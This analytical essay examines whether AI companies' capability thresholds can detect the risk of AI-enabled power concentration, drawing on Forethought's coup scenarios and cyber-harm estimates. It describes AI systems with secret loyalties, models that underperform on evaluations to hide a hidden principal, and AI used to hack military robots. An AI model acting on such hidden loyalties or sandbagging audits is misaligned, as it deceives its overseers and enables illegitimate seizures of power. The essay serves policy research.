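# Whether capability thresholds can capture the risk of AI-enabled power concentration

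## How capability triggers work and what AI-enabled power concentration means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents, under names such as "safety framework" or "responsible scaling policy", that describe how they will test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve documents contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

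METR's table of the threats that the twelve cover does not include the danger that one person or a small group will use AI to seize power or make their existing power permanent. Several research groups now rank that danger among the most serious that AI poses. Whether a capability threshold could capture it depends on how thresholds work and on what exactly they would have to capture.

### A threshold, step by step

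Most thresholds are based on an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place, and that it will delay the work if it does not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment by working through one example, a model that can guide a novice in making a biological or chemical weapon.

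The example depends on the claim that such attacks are rare because most people lack the expertise, and few of those who have it want to kill on a large scale. Some of these weapons need only a modest budget and no especially scarce materials. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, photographs and video. If a model could coach novices as well as an expert, far more people would be able to attempt an attack, because anyone with access to the model would have a coach.

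Defining the capability takes precision. Karnofsky's "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes the person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and he suggests that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. Companies define their thresholds more loosely. In the text that METR reproduces, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.

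Next, somebody has to build a test. In the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, researchers would recruit determined novices, give some of them the model and the others only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group produced and released a weapon. Researchers can instead set people the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism in place of the pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert take the model's place over Slack, which shows where in the process advice helps most and yields transcripts that evaluators can turn into automatic questions. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk people care about.

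The quiz's designers deliberately make it easier than the real task, so a model that fails is unlikely to be much of a weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be a good one. A model may also fail because the testers prompted it badly or withheld tools that a real user would have, or pass because it had memorised similar questions. To allow for this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes that the developer set the level for action below the tripwire itself, as a buffer, and act when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

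The example then requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. It must also store the model so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. To check the safeguards on use, a "red team" attacks them and certifies them only if its attacks fail. A developer that cannot provide both protections should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice means stopping development when the warning signs appear. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the same structure as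 two thresholds in sequence, one for the worrying ability and another for whether the safeguards make further training or deployment acceptable.

Capability triggers have been harder to apply in practice. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, admitted that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. In such cases the company applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, and in May 2025 it activated its stricter set, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. A trigger can therefore do some good even without a clear measurement. But biology is a comparatively easy case, because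 the weapon is identifiable and it is fairly clear what an attacker would need to know.

The promise to delay has also proved weaker than it sounded. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, reports two of the company's reasons: pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, and crossing a threshold had such serious consequences that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his own post on the change, Karnofsky maintained that his writing on if-then commitments was always meant to work through government policy and had generally allowed for escape clauses. A reader pointed to the sentence about delay in the Carnegie primer and found Karnofsky's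 interpretation strange. The reader has a point, as I think most people would have taken the sentence literally.

Companies do still hold models back. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left open a further delay in January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Outsiders have trouble judging whether these delays fulfill the companies' commitments. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling et al. (2025) scored the published frameworks and calculated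 that a company with every leading practice now in use among its peers would score 51 percent, almost triple the median.

### What counts as power concentration

Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. The worry about AI is that power could become far more concentrated than this.

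In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs try to define where on that scale concentration becomes extreme. They define power, roughly as the sociologist Max Weber did, as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough economic, political or military power, or enough control over facts and knowledge ("epistemic" power), to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A case must satisfy all three components of this definition.

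AI must first enable the actor to acquire power, most obviously through unequal access to the best models. A lead might build up gradually in one company or country, grow rapidly if AI systems begin to improve themselves, or pass suddenly to someone who hacks a system or takes control of it by force or by law. Unequal access to hardware can have a similar effect. Stead and Hobbs note that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They also describe how a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. A government could gain more than others from the same AI because it also has a police force.

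The second component is disempowerment. The actor must use its advantage against others, for instance through surveillance and repression, military coercion, making governments depend on infrastructure it owns, or shaping what a population knows and believes. A very powerful company or state that does not disempower others is not a case of AI-enabled power concentration.

Entrenchment is the last part of the definition, and a major one. Rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, officials and intelligence chiefs who might turn on them. Ordinary people could withhold their labour, and armies needed recruits. Foreign rivals could overtake a stagnant regime, and every ruler eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these limits on power. Loyal AI systems could replace the coalition and the workforce, a self-reinforcing technical lead could keep rivals behind,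 and values built into AI systems could outlast the person who chose them.

Other writers define power concentration differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes "power centralization" as a concentration of power and resources that leads to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality. Under that definition, much of the harm could occur without anyone losing the ability to vote a government out. On the stronger definition, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. That explanation belongs under entrenchment in Stead and Hobbs's scheme. History offers the least guidance on this part because every past ruler depended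 on other people.

80,000 Hours describes three routes to the extreme outcome. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take over existing institutions, for instance through a coup with automated military forces. The second is economic. A company or country could become so rich that it can bypass those institutions, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes lose a reason to serve them. The third is interference with public knowledge, through secrecy, biased AI advisers or persuasion campaigns, which could leave most people unable to see what is happening or to organise against it. The routes reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information.

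The same profile also lists reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less powerful than its developers expect, laggards may catch up, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Capability triggers suit some routes to concentrated power better than others. Karnofsky warns in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments fit badly with risks that build up through many smaller incidents. A trigger therefore suits a coup, which is a discrete event that people can prepare for in advance, better than a slow shift of wealth and influence, which has no obvious moment when the trigger should apply.

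### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Researchers have worked out the power grab in more detail than the other routes. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and that soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse. They identify three risk factors that could remove this check.

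One is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including orders that could later enable a coup. The same problem could arise in a military, where a government under pressure from a foreign rival might deploy a system before settling whom it obeys when the head of state gives an illegal order.

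Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. They concede that in 2025 it would have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed, because it takes a lot of technical work by many people. If AI systems did that work, this would be easier. An executive could have each generation of systems build the loyalty into the next, until a loyal system was running in military hardware. Whether auditors could find the loyalty is an open question, since detection methods will improve too.

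The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that one actor or a few can use an AI capability that those who might check them cannot. According to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the relevant capabilities include weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. A group with exclusive access to these could secretly build an autonomous force or get superhuman advice on a traditional takeover, even if the army used no AI. If the army had already deployed autonomous systems widely, the group could also try to hack them.

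Of these, only exclusive access comes close to being a question of capability. Suppose a company trains two equally skilled versions of a model, one to respect the law and the other to obey the chief executive. Both could get the same score on a test of biology or hacking. They differ in how the company built them and whom they obey, which evaluators can find out by inspecting training data, instructions and chains of command, or by testing how the model behaves when it gets an improper order. Secret loyalty is even harder to test for, because the hidden principal could tell the model to underperform on the evaluation.

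Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that all three factors, on Forethought's own account, require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025. A capability test could therefore mark the point at which such a coup becomes feasible, even if it could not identify the plotter. The test would be a very general warning about loyalty, though, because a well-governed system and a corrupted one would get the same result. It would be more useful for exclusive access, since it could at least establish that there is something worth monopolising. But it would still leave out the capability gap, which is the difference between the best AI one actor can use and the best available to those who could resist. The danger of a given skill may depend largely on that gap.

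### How access narrows

Access to the most capable AI can narrow because fewer projects stay at the frontier or because fewer people within a project can use its best systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect both.

The field of leading AI developers is already small and could shrink further. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. High costs favour fewer developers, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Building a frontier model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little, and markets with those costs tend towards natural monopoly. If AI systems come to do AI research, the first project to reach that point could widen its lead. A government might also merge the projects for security,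 and a US congressional commission has already called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A leader with a large enough head start could then protect it by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition might keep access to advanced AI widespread. Progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while it answers, which could let more companies compete, and commercial rivalry could keep putting better models in consumers' hands. But even in a competitive market, consumers would get new models later than developers do. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress sped up, the same delay would mean a much larger capability gap.

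In 2025, access to models inside AI companies was still fairly broad. Employees could use "helpful-only" models, which aren't trained to refuse harmful requests, and the public later got a more restricted version. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reason to limit what their staff can do with them. Those limits may not constrain leaders. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could cite national security. Automation would narrow access further. Human researchers need the best models to do their work, so a company that hands research over to AI loses that reason to give other people access. It also loses employees who might have noticed something wrong and reported it.

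Leaders could also keep the extent of their advantage secret. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, no rule required a company to disclose publicly what its internally deployed models could do. Since then, Anthropic's 2026 policy has committed it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which must cover internal models if the company judges that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Williams and Freund welcome this and add that no other frontier company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They also point out that the arrangement still relies largely on self-reporting, which is a weak protection when the concern is about the people who write or approve the report.

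Ordinary safety measures can lengthen the lag. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. If a model stops at internal deployment, employees can use it for practical work and outsiders cannot. There may be excellent reasons to stop it there, and nothing in either case suggests a bid for power, but the effect on who has access is the same whatever the motive.

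*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes tiered access to AI, points out that existing thresholds put duties on developers as their models become more capable but hardly address which customers may use those capabilities. With power concentration, this gap extends to the people who have the model before anyone else does. In the weapons example, the developer guarded the model against outsiders, such as a novice with a grudge or a thief who wanted the weights. People with bad intentions already existed and lacked only a sufficiently capable model, so it made sense to measure the model. With power concentration, the developer may be the threat. Two companies could have models with exactly the same capabilities, but in one the board, staff and government can all use the model, while in the other only a single executive can. It is therefore unclear whether testing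 what a model can do would reveal a danger that depends on who controls it.

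## Why the danger depends on who else has the system

The most explicit published account of how access affects danger comes from research on misuse. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert AI companies' differently worded thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons into a common unit, expected harm. Their simple calculation implies that the fewer people who can use a dangerous model, the better. That makes sense for cybercrime, but it can be wrong for power concentration.

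### How access enters the calculation

For each type of attack, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from one success, which the paper measures in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological ones. AI could raise any of these three quantities. The harm due to AI is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

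For ransomware attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more. They give each of these 5,000 extra attempts a 60 percent chance of success, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten tries. At $4 million per success, the extra harm comes to $12 billion a year. Across ten types of attack, the total is $67.9 billion.

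That total applies to a model that anyone can use through a public interface. For any other release condition, it is multiplied by an exposure factor. The factor depends on how easily an attacker can get access, how much of the model's ability survives the safeguards, how many requests the attacker can make, and how likely monitoring is to miss them. It also includes an allowance for leaks. The factor is 1 for a public interface, by definition, and 2 for downloadable weights, because people can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools.

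| Release condition | Exposure factor | Estimated cyber harm due to AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Some rows have a range because the factor also depends on the attacker. Identity checks would keep out almost all low-skill criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could pose as a legitimate customer.

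These figures are very rough. The paper describes its exposure factors as guesses, and the dollar amounts all scale with an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper makes a strong claim only about the public interface, where the harm exceeds its reference level of $1 billion a year across that whole range. But the order of the rows doesn't depend on precise numbers, because if the attackers are strangers, every restriction on access keeps some of them out.

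The paper sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skill criminals to state operators, none of which is the developer's own management. It accounts for insiders only through an allowance for leaks, which rounds to zero for internal use. That is reasonable for ransomware, since the head of an AI company has little to gain from extorting small businesses. But the company's management is one of the main groups that might attempt a coup, and restricting the system to internal use leaves them with its full capability.

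In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson, of Forethought, argues that AI would cause a bioterrorist attack only if companies made dangerous systems so widely available that they reached the tiny number of poorly resourced people who want to carry one out. Many more people want power, he says, and some of them will control the most advanced AI by default.

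### Two worlds with the same test result

Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, power has to work against resistance, so how much AI adds to someone's power depends partly on what AI the people resisting them have.

Suppose that a model scores 160 on a capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. In one world, everyone has this model. In another, a single actor has it, and the best model available to anyone else scores 145. Evaluators will get 160 in both worlds because they are testing the same model, so it crosses a threshold of 150 in both and a threshold of 170 in neither. No threshold separates the two worlds, and a more accurate test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same score more precisely.

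The exposure factor does separate the two worlds, but it ranks them in the opposite order. It gives a 1 or a 2 to the world where everyone has the model and roughly zero to the world where one actor has it.

A gap of 15 points can open quickly. On Anthropic's own version of such an index, which Anterola and colleagues read off a chart, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. A company improving at that rate could get about 15 points ahead of publicly available models by keeping its newest model to itself for four and a half months, as long as nobody else released an equally good one. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's scores rose by only about 16 points a year, so the same delay would have produced a gap of about six points.

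Forethought argues that if everyone had the capabilities that help with seizing power, it would still be hard for a small group to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Davidson says that leaders who dismantle a democracy from within usually meet opposition, and that the struggle can go either way for years. In Venezuela, for example, the eventual autocrat's opponents at one stage put him in jail. Superhuman advice on strategy and law would give such a leader a great advantage, but much of it would disappear if the courts, the opposition parties and the press could get advice of the same quality.

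A model's level of capability still matters, because a 15-point lead won't enable an actor to seize power if the model is too weak to help much. The danger depends on both the model's level and its lead over other models, but a capability threshold measures only the level.

Filan objected that other people could use powerful AI to stop the plotter. Davidson answered that they might fail because their AI is less capable, or because the plotter may decide whose orders the AI in the army and government follows. A president who has the military's robots programmed to obey him needs no secret adviser, because, as Davidson put it, "the strategy was just quite obvious". His opponents may have equally good AI, but they cannot install it on robots that the government controls, and it has no legal authority to act.

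Davidson also thought it "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. He expected such a leader to use that access mostly to get loyal AI systems into the army and government. The exception is AI so advanced that it could design powerful weapons and build them in automated factories before anyone intervened.

So a capability gap may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coup. Equal access to the best models would not reduce the danger of an obedient robot army. The argument is therefore narrower but still important: when the danger does come from exclusive access, it cannot be detected from the model's score.

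### When the safeguard widens the gap

Companies usually respond to a crossed threshold by restricting access. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's "High" level for cyber capability in April 2026, the company added safeguards to the public release and launched a Trusted Access programme. Anterola and colleagues present this as an example of a threshold commitment that works, and it does work against misuse. But their analysis of the most advanced models found that, as of June 2026, internal use was the only release condition that clearly kept the expected harm at an acceptable level.

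That finding also applies to the illustration. Suppose a company has just trained a model that scores 160, while everyone else has one that scores 145. Releasing the model to everyone would close the gap, but it crosses the threshold for cyber capability, so the company keeps it internal. In the misuse calculation, expected harm falls from $67.9 billion to almost nothing. However, the gap stays at 15 points and will probably grow when the company trains its next model.

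In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, but the president and a few senior officials keep access to the best cyber tools. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses these tools to hack the army's robots and impose martial law. The restriction does not stop him, and it leaves his opponents without comparable tools.

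Forethought also suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who might attempt a coup if they found themselves with the means but would not spend years planning one. This makes well-meant restrictions more worrying, because a safety rule could give someone an opportunity they had not sought.

Still, restricting access does not always make power concentration more likely. The effect depends on the capability, because a lead in troubleshooting laboratory protocols is of little use for taking power from a parliament. It also depends on whether the restrictions apply to the people in charge, and on whether anyone else has a comparable model. If three rival companies each keep a model scoring 160 to themselves, the public lacks that level of capability, but no single company has exclusive access to it.

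Even two companies with separately built systems might provide much of the benefit. Davidson told AXRP that each system could audit the other for secret loyalties. An army could also deploy both, with one company's AI controlling a robot and the other's able to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. In the misuse calculation, however, a second organisation with the model only adds another place from which it could leak.

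### A threshold as a clock

A defender of capability thresholds could accept all of this and reply that a threshold only needs to show when protections are due, not detect a plot. Forethought itself recommends having certain measures in place by the time AI can first meaningfully assist with a coup, a point that a capability threshold could mark. These measures include audits for secret loyalties, disclosure of what models can do, and wider sharing of capabilities.

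Many laws work this way. A country may require a company to hire an outside auditor once its revenue passes a set amount, even though revenue doesn't show whether its accounts are honest. A law could similarly require a developer to open its internal models to inspection at a score of 160, without implying that the developer has bad intentions.

This reply succeeds only if the threshold leads to different safeguards from the usual ones. If a score of 160 leads only to tighter limits on access, it may widen the gap. Exclusive access is harder to exploit if the developer must also tell legislators what the model can do and give auditors access.

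The threshold also has to apply early enough. In a separate proposal for detecting sudden jumps in AI progress, Anterola and colleagues note that the best date to use is when a model becomes available inside the company, but that outsiders often know only the release date. A company could even delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold, and outside auditors might then have to examine its internal models. The period before release carries little risk of misuse by the public, because the public doesn't have the model yet, but it may be the most dangerous period for a power grab by insiders.

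Choosing the level is also hard. A model scoring 160 might pose little danger to a country whose courts, army and opposition all have equally good models, while a model scoring 150 might be dangerous if opponents' models score only 110. A single number can therefore only be a guess at the earliest date when the danger becomes plausible, so it should be set low. Forethought gives another reason to set it low, which is that once AI can automate AI research, the capabilities that help with coups might all arrive soon afterwards and at around the same time. Protections, including rules on whom military AI systems must obey, take much longer to prepare.

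### Skills that favour the attacker

The argument about exclusive access depends on actors being able to keep each other in check, which some skills don't allow. If two people can each make a pandemic virus, neither can use that skill to protect the public from the other, and teaching it to everyone would add attackers but no defenders.

Forethought would share some AI capabilities more widely than others. It would share general intellectual labour and strategic advice widely, ideally with the public. Where that is too risky, it would give access to many people inside the AI projects, their auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. It thinks governments and AI companies should use cyber skills to secure critical systems, with several people monitoring the work, before anyone deploys those skills widely. It also thinks neither private companies alone nor a small group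 of officials should pursue AI-driven weapons research without substantial oversight.

Cyber skills are the hard case because finding a flaw is the first step both to exploiting it and to repairing it. The estimate of $67.9 billion leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues assumed that defensive AI prevented some of the harm from the less sophisticated attacks, such as phishing and email fraud. If it prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks. They did not measure how well defenders would do. They also leave open whether defensive AI could stop an elite intruder, which is the question that matters most for a coup.

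The reply does refute the idea that releasing every model to everyone is the remedy for exclusive access, but it doesn't refute the claim that exclusive access is dangerous. If a skill favours attackers, an actor who alone has it is still dangerous, and perhaps more so, because the targets cannot easily defend themselves.

Some of the people who could resist a concentration of power need the model itself, while others need only the results of someone else's work with it. An army is safer from hacking if someone has already found and fixed the flaws in its robots, even if none of its officers has ever used the model that found them. But a legislature trying to judge whether a president's emergency decree is a pretext probably needs an AI adviser as good as the president's.

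### The same model with more computing power

The illustration assumed that people with the same model are equally strong, but some may have much more computing power to run it than others.

Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts at one budget might succeed at a larger one. They therefore insist that a cyber threshold must specify the budget. Whoever can afford a larger budget has, in effect, a more capable model.

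The results improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size requires ten times the budget. This limits the gain from spending more on a single attack, but it does not stop someone from running many attacks, or many research projects, at once. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a leading company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Its senior figures might be able to direct more of that computing power to their own projects. An ordinary customer with access to the same model might be able to run only a few copies.

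Even if everyone had the same model, the world could still be very unequal, because a company might run a billion copies while a customer runs a few. This is a good objection to the claim that equal access to a model produces a balance of power, but it doesn't support capability thresholds. A test with a fixed budget gives the same score in both cases, so the threshold doesn't capture differences in computing power, just as it doesn't capture differences in which models people have.

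Widening access is harder because even downloadable weights would do little for people without the hardware to run them. Among other measures, 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more actors can run advanced AI. Building them would take far longer than giving a parliament's advisers access to an existing system.

### Whether a gap will open, and whether it would be bad

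All of this matters less if a large capability gap is unlikely. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay distributed by default. One is that automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, in which case no company could keep a big lead. Another is that people might hesitate to attempt a power grab with AI they do not trust, because the AI could turn on them.

Filan pressed this last point in the AXRP interview. He asked whether a chief executive who can train an AI to hide its loyalties from auditors shouldn't also worry that it is hiding something from him. Davidson was not convinced. He said the company could hold back a sophisticated test that it had never trained the AI to pass, and rely on the result. But he conceded that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to push its systems into the military, which would make a coup harder. He gave what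 he called a "very made up" estimate of about 10 percent for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States.

If the optimists are right, exclusive access to a model will be rare, and there will be less need for any trigger. That would be a good reason to worry less about power concentration, but a capability score would still be no better at detecting it. Access also may not stay broad if safety policy keeps narrowing it. 80,000 Hours expects people who hold power today to resist, but that depends on their being able to tell what is going on. They are less likely to notice if the most capable models never leave the companies that built them.

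The other counterargument is that concentration could make the world safer in some respects. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could no longer go to war with each other. Fewer people would have dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but replies that the same risks can be managed in other ways, including regulation, international coordination and better technical safeguards. It adds that the struggle to become the sole power could make everyone more reckless. On balance, it is unsure whether concentration would help or hurt with other AI risks.

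The estimates of cyber harm seem to support this counterargument only in part. Moving from a public interface to trusted users cuts the estimated harm from $67.9 billion a year to $0.32 billion. Moving from trusted users to internal use can save at most the remaining $0.32 billion, less than half a percent of the original figure. If those numbers are even roughly right, nearly all the benefit of restricting access comes from limiting it to trusted users. That strongly supports keeping some models from the general public, but gives little reason to keep them from auditors, legislators and a second developer. Biological weapons may be different, because a single leak could be catastrophic, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to make a similar estimate for them.

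80,000 Hours proposes something like this middle course. Developers would share their best capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't. The choice of actors would matter a great deal, because a programme designed to prevent misuse will select users who are unlikely to commit crimes with the model, and some of them, such as a bank's security team, could not stop a coup.

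80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Davidson accepts that even a single national project could reduce the risk of a coup if its designers made that an explicit aim, mainly because companies and the executive now face so few constraints. He thinks several regulated projects, with rules on transparency and safety, would probably reduce the risk further.

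## Whether power concentration meets the tests for a tracked risk

A threshold commits a company to testing and to safeguards that may be expensive, so companies don't set one for every danger. In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria that a risk must meet to be tracked, and Karnofsky had proposed a similar set four months earlier. Power concentration easily meets some of these criteria, but the ones about measurement and damage are harder to meet.

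### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for "Tracked Categories" of capability. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. Forethought's coup scenarios provide several. OpenAI itself describes a similar one, warning that a model with its highest level of cyber skill could let one actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems. The coup scenarios meet this test even if they depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, because OpenAI requires only a pathway, not a high probability, and already tracks AI self-improvement, whose worst dangers also lie in the future. A slow concentration of wealth is harder to fit in, because it also depends on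 markets, tax law and elections, where AI is one cause among many.

OpenAI can call a risk measurable only if it has capability evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A model's score can't do this for exclusive access, since the score is the same whether one person has the model or everyone does. Comparing the scores of OpenAI's best internal model and the best public models would be a useful measure of the capability gap, but it would miss rivals' unreleased models. No test of a model can show which executives can use it without supervision. OpenAI could find that out from access logs, but these aren't capability evaluations. So the risk is partly measurable, though much of the measuring would need methods that the criterion doesn't mention.

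OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A violent coup in a large country could reach either level, but a bloodless one might reach neither. If the new ruler confiscates companies worth $500 billion, the owners lose what the ruler gains, and total wealth stays the same. Bad government may cost the country far more later, but nobody can say how much. Millions of people would also permanently lose the ability to remove their rulers, a loss that neither measure covers. If a bloodless takeover fails this criterion, that seems a better reason to doubt the definition than to think the harm minor.

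OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021, or if it was previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Coups are much older than 2021, but a company executive with no army could not have taken over a country then, and no ruler could have replaced every soldier and official who might refuse an order. OpenAI's biological threshold also covers a known harm by new actors, since the weapons are already known and only the novices who could make them are new. A power grab that needs almost no human cooperation therefore meets the test, but growing inequality does not unless it goes well beyond anything that existed before AI.

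The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately, or that it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, power concentration is extreme only if nobody can meaningfully reverse it, so it meets the criterion automatically. It is harder to show that a real takeover would be permanent. Many past coups failed or collapsed, and there is no precedent for the prediction that AI would make the next one last. The slow routes can qualify too, since irreversible harm doesn't have to be sudden. But a trigger can't help once a slow change has clearly become irreversible.

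When OpenAI adopted these criteria, it removed a related risk, persuasion, from the framework, saying that it did not fit and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. OpenAI could leave out power concentration for the same reason, and it would be partly right, since no company can reform a country's army. But rules for customers do little to stop the company's own leaders from using its AI to concentrate power.

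OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for Tracked Categories. It promises to develop threat models and evaluations for these and to share its findings where feasible. Nuclear weapons are on the list even though OpenAI says it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, so a risk can qualify before anyone knows how to measure it. The other four entries are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, and the ability to undermine safeguards. Power concentration is not on the list, though it would fit better there than among the Tracked Categories. OpenAI would first have to describe it as a capability, perhaps as the ability to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

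### Karnofsky's conditions

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes five conditions for choosing a tripwire, as a starting point for debate. They set a lower minimum for economic damage than OpenAI's criteria do, and they include more detail about the kind of test a tripwire needs.

He begins with a plausible threat model, meaning that a model with the capability would add to the risks society faces "by default, if widely deployed" without strong safeguards. This assumes that the danger comes from many people having access. That is true of biological weapons, where each new user is a potential attacker. But when the danger comes from exclusive access, wide deployment removes much of it. An evaluator who imagined everyone using the model might conclude that it posed no risk of a coup, and miss the case in which only one person has access.

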